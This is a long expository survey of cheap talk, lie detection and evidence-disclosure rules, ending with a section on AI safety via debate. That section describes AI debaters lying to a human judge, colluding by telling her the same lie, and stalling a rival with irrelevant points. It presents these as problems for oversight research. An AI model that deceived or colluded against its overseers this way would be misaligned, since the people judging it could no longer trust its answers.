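A contractor that always wants approval has no reason to prefer a correct decision. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) instead considers a speaker whose preferred answer rises with the truth but is always a fixed amount above it. Full honesty can then be possible even when the chance of exposing a lie is below one half, but raising that chance can make full honesty impossible.

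Suppose the truth is a number from 0 to 1, the speaker wants the judge's answer to be 0.1 higher than the truth, and its loss is the square of the distance between the answer and that target. If every speaker is honest and the judge believes them, each loses 0.01. If the truth is 0 and a speaker claims 0.1, it gets exactly the answer it wants unless someone exposes the lie. If the judge responds to exposure by answering 0, the speaker, like the debater on the false side, is no worse off than if it had told the truth.

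To deter this lie, she can respond to an exposed claim of 0.1 with an answer of 1, which is far above what a low speaker wants. This works if lies are exposed half the time, because the speaker would be risking a loss of 0.81 to avoid a loss of 0.01. But if exposure is 99% likely, the same answer gives a different speaker a reason to lie. A speaker with a truth of 0.9 wants an answer of 1, so they can claim 0.1, expect to be caught, and lose only about 0.008 on average. An answer of 0.5 would deter both of these speakers, but a speaker with a truth of 0.4 wants exactly that answer and would lie to get it. Whatever she answers, some speaker gains by falsely claiming 0.1.

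When exposure is certain, the problem disappears, because the judge can answer 0 and the low speaker cannot get away with its lie. Balbuzanov therefore finds that, with precise claims, full honesty is possible when exposure is certain and over a middle range of probabilities, but not when exposure is nearly certain. If the speaker wants an answer more than a quarter of the scale too high, full honesty with precise claims requires certain exposure. Allowing vague statements helps the judge here, because it makes full honesty possible whenever exposure is likely enough, whereas it hurt her when the speaker was committed and had no common interest with her.

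### What the rival has to pay

A rival, like the insurer with its surveys, will pay for checks only if enough claims are false. In the contractor example, lying stopped when L = 1 and d = 0.6. Suppose that, with these values, a check costs the rival 0.1 and a refusal is worth 1 to it. A check prevents approval 60% of the time if the claim is false and never if it is true, so it is worth paying for only if at least a sixth of claims are false.

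In equilibrium, about 9% of contractors with faulty work lie, so exactly a sixth of claims are false. The rival checks five claims in six, which lowers a liar's chance of exposure to one half. The owner now errs in 3% of cases, compared with none when checks were free.

*Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022) models a third-party fact-checker with its own aims, whose checks cost money and sometimes fail to settle whether a claim is true. The fact-checker does best by checking everything if the cost is below a threshold and nothing if it is above, so a small rise in cost can end checking altogether.

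The judge may also pay to check claims herself. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (Tam and Sadakane, 2022) describes the equilibrium that is best for her. Speakers in the highest states make precise, true claims, and those in the lowest states copy them, so she inspects such claims at random. Speakers in the middle make vague claims, which she never inspects. The paper finds that checking whether a claim is a lie serves her better than checking the state directly, because it gives the middle and high speakers a reason to be truthful. The ranking is reversed when the speaker is committed, because that speaker lies more often to make up for better lie detection.

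When checking becomes easier for the audience, a speaker can also provide less information. Lukyanov and Safaryan find this in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, which considers a speaker who commits to a public information policy and addresses a large audience, some of whom find checking easier than others. Any verifiable claim the speaker makes must be true.

### False accusations

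The rival in the worked example could expose only real lies. The owner would learn nothing from a bare "that's a lie", because the rival could say it whether or not it was true. An accusation that looks like proof but that she can't check is a bigger problem.

Suppose six in ten lies draw such an accusation, but so do one in ten true claims, and everyone accused receives a penalty of 1. If the owner refused every accused contractor, lying wouldn't be worthwhile. But if nobody lied, every accusation would be false, and she would want to ignore them all. A liar would then be approved every time and penalized six times in ten, which would make lying worthwhile.

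In equilibrium, about 7% of contractors with faulty work lie, just enough to make half of all accusations correct. The owner approves a third of accused contractors and everyone who isn't accused, and she errs in 5% of cases. If she could commit to refusing everyone accused, lying would stop and she would err in 3% of cases, always by refusing sound work. But to keep that commitment, she would have to refuse contractors she knew were honest.

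Min and Ederer find that occasional false alarms hurt a committed speaker without helping the judge. When exposure is weak and false alarms are rare, a 1% chance of a false alarm reduces the speaker's approvals by 1%, and the judge does no better than with no information.

Any detector that misses fewer lies is likely to raise more false alarms. Pawlick and colleagues find that speakers are more honest when the detector is better at catching lies than at avoiding false alarms. In their numerical results, though, the judge does best when the two kinds of error are equally common.

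A penalty for false accusations would deter the rival just as L deters the contractor. Suppose a false accusation wins the case unless later evidence exposes it, which happens with probability e and brings a penalty K. The rival then expects to lose by making one when e is above 1/(1 + K). For a similar reason, the second speaker in Sanesi and Vaccari's model caused few mistakes when she lost enough by lying.

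Too large a penalty would silence honest rivals who aren't certain. Suppose the truth will come out before the owner decides, and a rival is 80% sure that a claim is false. If the rival challenges the claim, it gains 1 if it is right and loses K if it is wrong, so it keeps quiet when K is more than 4.

### A rival who prefers to stay silent

A rival may also have good proof and decide not to use it. Perhaps it exaggerated in its own bid, and an accusation would lead the owner to inspect both bids. It may want to protect an employee who supplied the proof, or expect the contractor to return the favour on the next job.

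A contractor deciding whether to lie considers the chance that the rival will both find the lie and reveal it. If a rival finds six lies in ten but reveals only half of those, this chance, d, is 0.3, which is below the threshold when the penalty is 1. The share of contractors with faulty work who lie rises from zero to 61%, and the owner's error rises from zero to 30%.

She will do even worse if she doesn't know the rival is reluctant. She still believes d is 0.6, so she approves every claim the rival doesn't challenge. All the contractors with faulty work then lie, and seven in ten of them succeed. She errs in 49% of cases, compared with 30% if she had refused everyone.

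## Choosing the winner when each side can show only part of its evidence

Suppose both debaters show only genuine evidence, and the judge can check any item but has time for only a few. Each side will fill its share of the time, so she learns nothing from the number of items. She may still learn something from which items they choose, if she announces beforehand how she will choose the winner.

### Five rooms and two photographs

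Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, looked for the best such rule in a small model. In a building-trade version, a contractor has renovated five rooms, and an arbitrator must rule for either the contractor or the owner's surveyor. Each room is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others, so the 32 possible states are equally likely. The arbitrator wants to rule for the contractor if at least three rooms are good and for the surveyor otherwise. Both sides know which rooms are good. The contractor can show photographs only of good rooms and the surveyor only of bad ones, and neither can fake a photograph.

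The arbitrator has time for only two photographs. If she had time for three, she could ask the contractor for photographs of three good rooms and never make a mistake.

Suppose she gives both photographs to the contractor. If any two good rooms were enough to win, she would err in the ten states with exactly two good rooms. Now suppose rooms 1, 2 and 3 are upstairs and rooms 4 and 5 are downstairs. She does better by requiring both photographs to come from the same floor. A contractor with three good rooms always has two on one floor, so he can still win. She errs only in the four states where there are exactly two good rooms and they are on the same floor, and no rule with a single speaker makes fewer mistakes.

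She could instead ask both sides to show one photograph each at the same time. One of the best rules of this kind treats the rooms as a ring, with room 5 next to room 1, and the surveyor wins if the bad room he shows is next to the good room the contractor shows. If only rooms 1 and 2 are good, the surveyor can beat room 1 with room 5, and room 2 with room 3, but he has to guess which one the contractor will show. There are ten states in which neither side can be sure of winning, and the wrong side wins half the time in each, which amounts to five mistakes.

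She does best by letting the surveyor see the contractor's photograph before he replies:

| Good room the contractor shows | Bad rooms that win for the surveyor |
|---|---|
| Room 1 | Room 2 only |
| Room 2 | Room 3 or room 5 |
| Room 3 | Room 4 only |
| Room 4 | Room 2 or room 5 |
| Room 5 | Room 1 or room 4 |

The contractor can win by showing room 1 if room 2 is also good, because the surveyor then lacks the only reply that would defeat that argument. It can also win by showing room 2 if rooms 3 and 5 are good. Under this rule the arbitrator errs in three states. The contractor wrongly wins when only rooms 1 and 2 are good, or only rooms 3 and 4, and wrongly loses when the good rooms are 1, 3 and 5. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that three is the minimum number of errors. The arbitrator's error rate is 9.4%, compared with 12.5% for the best rule with one speaker and 15.6% for the best rule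 with simultaneous photographs.

### Why the force of a reply depends on what it answers

The order helps because the arbitrator also learns from the photographs the surveyor doesn't show. Suppose the contractor shows room 2 and the surveyor replies with room 1. The surveyor would have won by showing that room 3 or room 5 was bad, so the arbitrator can conclude that both are good, and she learns about four rooms from two photographs.

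For this to work, the same photograph must count for more against some openings than against others. A photograph of a bad room 3 wins as a reply to room 2 but loses as a reply to room 1, although every room matters equally to the decision. She also cannot rank the rooms from strong to weak, because the contractor wins by showing room 1 when the surveyor replies with room 3, and also by showing room 3 when the surveyor replies with room 1.

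Every best rule has pairs like this. Each of the contractor's five openings has a list of winning replies, and under a best rule these lists have at most eight entries in total. Five rooms make ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither room is a winning reply to the other.

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already expect replies to work this way. They asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent has proved that it got worse in Bangkok. The student has equally good proof that it improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but has time to present only one of them. Half the students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. In another group of 62 students, whose opponent cited Amsterdam instead of Bangkok, 78% chose Brussels.

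Those students may have assumed that education follows similar trends in neighbouring countries. A third group of 58 therefore got a question about two television channels. In it, an expert has reported which channel is better on each weekday, and the opponent quotes the report for Tuesday. Of this group, 69% thought Wednesday's report was a better reply than Thursday's. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, by Glazer and Rubinstein, describes one more question, in which the opponent praises the musician at the far left of a band. About 66% of students would reply by criticising the musician next to him rather than the one fourth from the left.

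A distant reply can suggest that the nearer ones would have helped the other side. If you answer Tuesday's report with Thursday's, the listener may conclude that Wednesday's went against you. The arbitrator in the five-room model makes the same kind of inference. However, the students were choosing what to say, so their answers show what speakers expect to be persuasive. The surveys didn't test whether listeners were persuaded, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

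Other models give similar advice for different reasons. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a single speaker may show one of several equally informative signals. The judge does best to put the signals in order beforehand and, when she is shown one, to assume that all the earlier ones were unfavourable. In *Effective Persuasion*, Chen and Olszewski find conditions on the debaters' preferences under which the second speaker should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong arguments with strong ones.

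### Rules that people could actually state

Nobody is likely to announce the table of winning replies at a real hearing. Glazer and Rubinstein expect debates to follow rules that people can express in ordinary language, which can remove the advantage of hearing both sides. Suppose the judge in the debate about capitals can distinguish only between the Far East, which has two of the five cities, and everywhere else. Under the best rule that allows a reply, the second speaker must answer with a city from the same region as the first speaker's, and the judge errs in seven states. If the judge instead asked one speaker for two cities from the same region, she would err in only four.

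In their later note, Glazer and Rubinstein try other vocabularies. If the aspects are arranged in a line and the second speaker can say only whether a reply concerns a neighbouring aspect, the judge makes at least five mistakes. If the aspects are ranked and the reply can concern only a higher or lower one, she makes at least ten.

Allowing only proved statements can also make the arbitrator's decisions less accurate. Suppose the contractor may name three rooms and say without proof that they are good, and the surveyor wins only if he shows that one of them is bad. The arbitrator then never makes a mistake, and she looks at no more than one photograph. Like the rules that Lipman and Seppi studied, this rule works because the rival can refute a false claim.

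She can also avoid all mistakes with genuine photographs alone if the contractor may show a bad room. If the contractor shows a good room, the surveyor has to reply with a bad one from the next two around the ring. If the contractor shows a bad room, the surveyor has to reply with another bad one, either the room just before the contractor's or one of the two after it. For example, if rooms 1, 3 and 4 are good and room 2 is bad, the contractor wins by showing room 2, because the surveyor could only reply with room 1, 3 or 4, and none of them is bad.

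A short hearing becomes less reliable when there are more aspects to consider. *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, by Chevaleyre and Maudet, studies rules for a single speaker with about 20 aspects. If the judge requires one particular set of aspects, her best choice is a set of just one, and she errs about 40% of the time. The paper also tries dividing 21 aspects into seven groups of three and asking the speaker to show any one complete group. It reports an error rate of 21% from limited experiments, though an exact count of the states gives about 27%. A judge who inspected three of the 21 aspects at random and followed the majority would err about 37% of the time, so she still does better by letting an interested party choose.

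### Thirty-two examples against eight

In the five-room model, the two sides have nearly equal amounts of evidence in every difficult state. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much a judge can achieve when one side has far more evidence than the other.

The judge has a list of possible scenarios and knows how likely each one is. In each scenario, one debater deserves to win, and each debater has a set of pieces of evidence it can show. The judge commits to a table that gives each debater's chance of winning for every pair of pieces they might show. The debaters then choose what to show at the same time, and either may show nothing. In the cases below, the judge's error is the probability that the undeserving debater wins.

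The main example is a politician who wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages coincided with higher or lower productivity. She recognises 200 historical periods and believes that 40 of them contain an increase. She believes that 32 of these cases support one side and eight support the other, but she doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists with opposite aims know all the cases. Each will show her four cases that support their own side, and she has time to check all eight cases she is shown.

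Both economists can produce four examples, so she learns nothing when they do. But the one with 32 has more to choose from. Suppose she announces extra credit for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a name has nothing to do with wages, yet the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that qualify.

She can use this freedom much more fully by judging each set of four as a whole. The economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 different sets of four, and the one with eight can choose among only 70. Suppose she puts all possible sets in a random order, publishes it, and promises to rule for whoever shows the higher-ranked set. Each economist shows its best set, and the best of all their sets is equally likely to be any one of the 36,030. The wrong economist has it with probability

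70/36,030 ≈ 0.2%

Most of this accuracy comes from ranking sets and not individual cases:

| Examples each side shows | Choices for the side with 32 | Choices for the side with 8 | Error with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

These are averages over all random rankings, so at least one ranking must do as well as the average.

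### Highlighting instead of ranking

The politician can do better still if each economist knows what the other can show. In Heckett and Conitzer's second construction, she highlights some sets at random for each economist. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one. For every pair of highlighted sets, she tosses a coin in advance and publishes which one will win. If neither economist shows a highlighted set, each wins with probability one half.

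A smaller case shows how this differs from ranking. Debater A deserves to win and can show P, Q or R. Debater B can show Y and either X or Z, but not both. In the first half of the table, the judge highlights P, Q, X and Z. In the second half, she ranks all six in the order Q, X, P, Z, R, Y. Each entry is A's chance of winning.

| Rule | A shows | B shows X | B shows Z | B shows Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
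| Highlighting | P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Highlighting | Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Highlighting | R | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ranking | P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking | Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking | R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under highlighting, A can always win if it knows what B holds. It shows Q if B has X, and P if B has Z. If A can't tell which of the two B has, it must guess, and it may lose half the time. Under ranking, A shows Q and doesn't need to know anything about B, but this particular ranking happens to favor A. B has two of the debaters' five items, so a random ranking would put one of B's at the top two times in five.

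With the economists' numbers, the politician highlights about one set in 222. The economist with eight cases has no highlighted set 73% of the time and rarely has more than one. The economist with 32 cases has about 162 highlighted sets. If the weaker side has one highlighted set, the stronger side loses only if the coin tosses between that set and each of its own 162 all go against it. Even if the weaker side has three, each of the stronger side's sets has a one in eight chance of beating all three, so at least one almost certainly does. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the politician errs with probability at most 0.000035, or about one in 29,000.

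Each time the ratio of the deserving side's number of choices to the other side's doubles, the error from ranking roughly halves. The error from highlighting eventually falls faster than any fixed power of that ratio.

These figures don't prove that the politician should hear both economists. If she asked just one of them for nine examples, she would always be right, since the side with eight couldn't produce them. She would do almost as well with her original limit of eight checks. The weaker economist has only one set of eight examples to show, while the stronger has about 10.5 million. If she published a random list containing two in every million possible sets, and ruled for the economist only if he showed a set from the list, she would err about once in a million. Here, hearing both sides helps when neither economist can present more than four examples. A similar rule for one economist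 showing four would err about 0.7% of the time.

### What no rule can guarantee

The two constructions give good rules when one side has much more to show. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so finding the best rule for a given debate is NP-hard, as it is for a judge with a single speaker. A computer can still quickly work out how well a proposed rule performs.

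The proof turns a logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle is to make each of several variables true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, such as "a is true or b is false". For each variable, there is a scenario in which debater 1 deserves to win and can show either "true" or "false". An error-free rule must make one of these two answers unbeatable in that scenario. For each condition, there is a scenario in which debater 2 deserves to win and debater 1 can show only values that would help to break the condition. Debater 2 can be sure of winning only if the unbeatable value of at least one variable in the condition satisfies it. An error-free rule therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and vice versa.

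When debaters don't know each other's evidence, some errors are unavoidable however cleverly the judge designs the rule. Suppose there are m possible arguments. The deserving debater has all of them, and the other has n of them, chosen at random. The undeserving debater can decide what it would say if it had all m, and say it if it happens to have that argument. It has it with probability n/m. In those cases it is arguing just as well as a debater with everything, so, averaged over which debater is the undeserving one, it wins at least half the time. The judge's error is therefore at least

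n/(2m)

Heckett and Conitzer show that some games have a floor below which no rule can reduce the error. For a game with 35,960 arguments against 70, this floor is just under 0.1%. Random ranking would give an error of 0.2%, so no rule could do much better than halve the error in such a game. Other games may allow a lower error.

Extra evidence can even hurt the side that deserves to win. In a debate based on rock, paper, scissors, suppose the undeserving debater holds one of the three at random and the deserving debater holds the one that beats it. The judge never errs if she applies the usual rules of the game and decides against anyone who shows nothing. But if the deserving debater holds all three, it can no longer work out from its own hand what its rival holds. By the formula above, the judge must then err at least one time in six. The extra evidence would do no harm if each debater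 could see what the other held.

The judge may also need to decide some debates by lottery. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, she errs 5% of the time with a rule that includes lotteries and at least 5.6% of the time without them. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) notes that Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the best rule needs no lotteries in a standard model with a single speaker.

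### Does the truth have more evidence?

In the wage example, the politician has defined the right answer as the one that more cases support. But eight countries where productivity collapsed could matter more to her than 32 where it rose slightly, and neither construction accounts for the size of an effect.

More generally, the rules identify which side has more evidence to choose from. If the side whose position is less true has more evidence in one dispute out of ten, the judge will be wrong about 10% of the time, and it hardly matters whether her rule adds an error of 0.2% or 0.000035.

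Debaters can also increase their supply of evidence. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that having more data gives a speaker a strategic advantage regardless of the data's value, so speakers may collect too much when it is easy to collect. Suppose the economist with eight cases splits each country into five regions and presents every region as a separate example, which produces 40 cases and 91,390 sets of four. If the other economist doesn't do the same, the one with weaker evidence wins about 72% of the time under a random ranking. The politician can prevent this by fixing the list of eligible cases in advance, as she does with her 200 periods, but she needs to know enough about the subject to draw up a fair list.

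### Imperfect checks

The politician in the example checks that every case supports the side that submitted it, and an economist who misdescribes a case loses immediately. But a busy judge may miss some misdescribed cases.

Suppose the politician has a one in ten chance of overlooking each false example. The economist with eight cases can now present some of its rival's 32 as its own. If it knows its honest rival's highest-ranked set, it can work out the fewest false examples it needs to beat that set. It has no reason to avoid using them, because it would lose without them. It needs none in 0.2% of debates and only one in another 4.7%. Including debates where it needs more, it wins about 1% of the time, five times as often as it would with perfect checks. If the politician overlooked half of all false examples, this economist would win about 13% of the time.

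The ranking makes this problem worse in one respect. The judge has told the economist exactly which false set would win.

### Keeping to the rule

Heckett and Conitzer assume that the judge can bind herself to any rule, but the arbitrator in the five-room model doesn't need to bind herself. Suppose the contractor opens with the lowest-numbered room that the surveyor can't beat, if there is one, and the surveyor gives a winning reply whenever he can. After an opening of room 1, the arbitrator is 75% sure that the contractor deserves to win if the reply is room 3, but only 20% sure if it is room 2. In both cases she wants to follow the table of winning replies.

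The same game has another equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe as particularly natural. The contractor shows its lowest-numbered good room, the surveyor replies with the next bad room after it, and the arbitrator infers what she can about the rooms they skipped. In this equilibrium she errs in seven states instead of three. Announcing the better rule may therefore be useful even though she would not want to break it, because both sides then know which equilibrium to play.

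Random ranking has a similar property in the wage example. If both economists show their highest-ranked sets, the higher of the two probably came from the economist with more sets to choose from, so the politician is willing to rule for that economist. But if she hadn't published a ranking, they might show any four cases, and she could do no better than toss a coin.

Debates with several rounds are harder to fit into this framework. In principle, the judge can treat a debater's whole plan as a single choice, such as "I will open with A, and if my rival says B, I will reply with C", and her table can reward some plans and not others. In practice, she hears only what the debaters say, so she can't judge a plan by a reply that the debater never had occasion to give. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether a judge can achieve similarly low errors when her rule can depend only on what she hears.

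### A rule too large to read

There are about 65 million ways to choose four periods from 200. A full table for the wage debate would have a row and a column for each of them, or more than 4,000 trillion entries. Just highlighting sets means considering about 129 million pairs of an economist and a set.

A judge could shorten the rule by publishing a formula that turns any set of examples into a number that looks random. An economist with a computer could apply it to 35,960 sets in moments. But the best set can still be hard to find. A debater who had 1,000 cases and could show ten would have more than 10²³ sets to try. If both debaters have far more sets than they can examine, and each has time to try a million, their chances of winning are equal, however much more evidence one of them has. A debater with a faster computer could try more sets and would have the advantage.

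Choosing which evidence to show can be hard for debaters even when the judge hasn't announced any unusual rule. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) considers a speaker who knows a set of true facts and wants to raise a listener's belief above some threshold. Deciding whether any selection of the facts will do this is NP-complete. The models in this section all assume that debaters find their best selection, so a judge who draws conclusions from what debaters leave out may be misled when they have failed to find it.

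*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) studies games in which the players have too many possible arguments to list. It gives each player a procedure that searches for the best choice, and the players use this procedure to improve their play over many repetitions. According to Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, average play under this method approaches an equilibrium, but the method assumes that the equilibrium gives the right answer and never requires the debaters to learn how the judge decides.

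Lechner and colleagues drop this last assumption. Their debaters know only a range of rules that the judge might be using. In each round they face a new question, and one of them proposes an answer. After the arguments they hear a single verdict, but they never see the correct answer. In some cases, debaters who compete can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to discover the rule make only a limited number of mistakes.

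Occasional wrong verdicts can cause such learners to make many more mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the supposed answer after each guess, a learner can limit the extra mistakes caused by k wrong answers to about k, plus a smaller term. For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a debate problem that the best learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If she gives k wrong verdicts, every learner's mistakes can grow in proportion to d times k. The debaters' error rate may therefore always stay above the judge's, even if she rarely errs.

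## AI debate: deciding a long argument by checking one disputed step

The politician in the last section could check any case she was shown, but not all of them. A person supervising an AI system has a similar problem when the system's answer depends on millions of steps, each simple enough to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system look for a faulty step, so that the person judging has to consider only the disputed step.

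### The debate game

Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. In training, the systems play many of these games, often against copies of themselves. After training, a user can take a system's answer without holding a debate.

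Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second points out that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can't add anything it expects would change the judge's mind. The debaters never list every advantage and drawback of the two places. If the first debater drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii, it loses, because the second only had to name a better place than Alaska.

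The proposal rests on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, to win, a debater should give an answer that will survive attack. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the premise holds for a particular judge and kind of question. They let debaters choose which answer to defend, and this changes the incentive to lie, as an earlier section explained.

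The debaters' rewards have to be opposed. If the judge rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, they could tell her the same lie. Even with opposed rewards, training might cycle. Both debaters could become honest and lose the ability to spot lies, and then one of them could start lying again and win for a while.

### Following one branch

Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that a house extension is safe, and the other, the challenger, denies it. Everyone agrees that the extension is safe if the roof and the wiring are both safe. The roof is safe if either the old beams or the new steel can hold it up. The wiring is safe if it passed either of two inspections. The debaters know whether each of these four conditions holds, but the judge has time to check only one.

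| Part of the extension | Fact that would make it safe | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | The old beams can hold it up | No |
| Roof | The new steel can hold it up | Yes |
| Wiring | It passed the first inspection | No |
| Wiring | It passed the second inspection | No |

The challenger first names the part it says is unsafe. The proposer then names a fact it says makes that part safe, and the judge checks that fact. If the challenger names the wiring, the proposer loses, because both facts it could name are false. If the challenger mistakenly names the roof, the proposer can point to the new steel and win. So the judge reaches the right verdict after one check, provided the challenger names the right part.

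*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game on trees of any size. Each extra choice doubles the number of facts the tree can hold, so 20 choices can lead the judge to one fact out of about a million.

The method also works for calculations. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If it says 15 up to 50 and 11 above, the challenger disputes the second figure, which should be 10. The proposer then has to divide that range too, and the challenger again picks the half with the wrong count. After six divisions they might reach the single number 91, which the proposer has to call prime. The judge only has to check some additions and whether 91 is prime. She sees that it is 7 × 13, so the proposer loses.

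### What a weak judge can decide in theory

Computer scientists group yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. A question is in P if a computer can answer it quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. It is in PSPACE if a computer can answer it with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it includes much more.

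Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program. The program can settle questions in P on its own, and questions in NP with one adviser who supplies a proof. With two debaters who play perfectly and can make more statements when the question is longer, it can settle any question in PSPACE.

The proof relies on a standard theorem. For every type of question in PSPACE, there is a fast judging program H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

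there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ … such that H accepts (q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Each x stands for a statement in a debate. The debater arguing for "yes" chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and its rival chooses the others. If the formula is true, the "yes" side can win whatever its rival replies; otherwise, the "no" side can always win.

Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy, since they don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. It suggests that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve if the debaters are strong enough. But the debaters may have to be impossibly strong. To count the primes below a 100-digit number, the debate needs only about 330 divisions, but the honest debater must know the counts, which would take roughly 10⁵⁰ operations to find with the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite.

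The theorem also assumes a judge who always applies the rule correctly. A human judge may stick to what she already believes, whatever the debaters say. Two debaters disputing a proof thousands of pages long may narrow their disagreement to one inference, but that inference could be about objects the judge has never heard of. She would have to judge whether it was logical without knowing what the words meant.

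Following one branch also works poorly when a conclusion depends on many weak pieces of evidence. A challenger could win by showing that one piece is weak, even though nobody claimed it was strong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a challenger can attack a point only if the stated confidence is too high. A later protocol makes this idea precise.

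### The image experiment

In 2018, language models were not good enough to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, both sides saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels. They could not misreport a pixel. A search program chose their moves, trying 10,000 continuations each time and using the judge to see how each would end. In one version, the liar had to name its digit at the start, and the judge chose between the two named digits. In the other, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

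| Correct verdicts | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar names no digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The first and last rows are not quite comparable. The judge chose from ten digits when shown random pixels but from only two in the debate. However, the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any worked.

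Committing to a digit made lying much harder, because the liar could no longer change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater did better when it moved second, winning 68.4% of games compared with 51.0% when it moved first.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short account for a general audience, suggests that an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. The liar's successes fit this explanation. It did best when claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it found a 5 especially easy to pass off as an 8. The honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules let debaters show only non-black pixels.

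The researchers also played an informal game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. One might say a spot was a cat's green eye, and the other that it was a blade of grass. A debater who heard a false claim about a pixel's colour could win by revealing that pixel, so letting the claim pass amounted to accepting it. The honest side usually won. Most statements needed no proof because the rival could have refuted them, as with the repair contractor's claims about damage.

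### Debaters who can only reveal true facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the right answer to a question is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of them. After each debater has given an answer, they take turns to reveal N features each. They can't misreport a feature, because Kovařík and Carey assume that the rival would point out the lie and the judge would check and punish it. The judge then forms an estimate f̂, and debater 1 receives

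|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, so a debater does well if its answer is closer to the judge's estimate than its rival's answer is. The judge updates her estimate correctly on each feature, but as if the debaters had picked the features without regard to what they showed. Like the naive clients in earlier sections, she infers nothing from what they leave out.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the final estimate is correct. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the estimate can be as wrong as possible.

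For example, suppose the question is whether all ten joints in a roof are sound. Each joint is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each debater can reveal three features of the roof. All ten joints are in fact sound. The honest debater reveals three sound joints, and its rival reveals irrelevant details about the paint. The judge's estimate rises from about 0.1% to 0.8%, though the right answer is 100%. Both debaters can foresee this, so both answer 0.8% at the start.

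A less naive judge would notice that the rival could have settled the matter by showing one faulty joint. The problem also disappears if a debater can claim that all ten joints are sound and its rival must then refute the claim. Kovařík and Carey think allowing such broad claims is an especially promising way to improve the model.

On other questions, the judge keeps changing her mind. Suppose she must decide whether the number of faulty joints is odd. There are five joints, each with a 1% chance of being faulty, and in fact all five are. At first she thinks there is a 5% chance that the number is odd. Her estimate rises to 96% after she sees one faulty joint, then falls to 3% after she sees a second. Each faulty joint she sees reverses her answer, and she is confident every time.

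A debater can also waste its rival's time. It might show a letter refusing planning permission, which forces the rival to spend a turn showing a later letter that granted it. If there are enough of these unlikely problems with equally unlikely solutions, the honest side may never get to present its own case. The problem is worse when each one takes several turns to answer.

Feature debates work better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim. Each fact then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a fixed amount, regardless of what else the judge has seen, and each debater's best strategy is to show its strongest evidence. The judge errs only to the extent that one side has more unshown evidence than the other.

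That can still be a large error. Suppose the odds that a claim is true start even, three reports each multiply them by 4, and ten weaker reports each halve them. Taken together, the reports make the claim 6% likely. If each debater can show only three reports, the judge ends up 89% sure that the claim is true. With a limit of six each she ends up at 50%, and with a limit of ten she reaches the correct 6%. If the debaters show their strongest reports first, she knows that each side's remaining reports are no stronger than the last one it showed. If she also knows how many reports matter, she can work out how wrong she might be.

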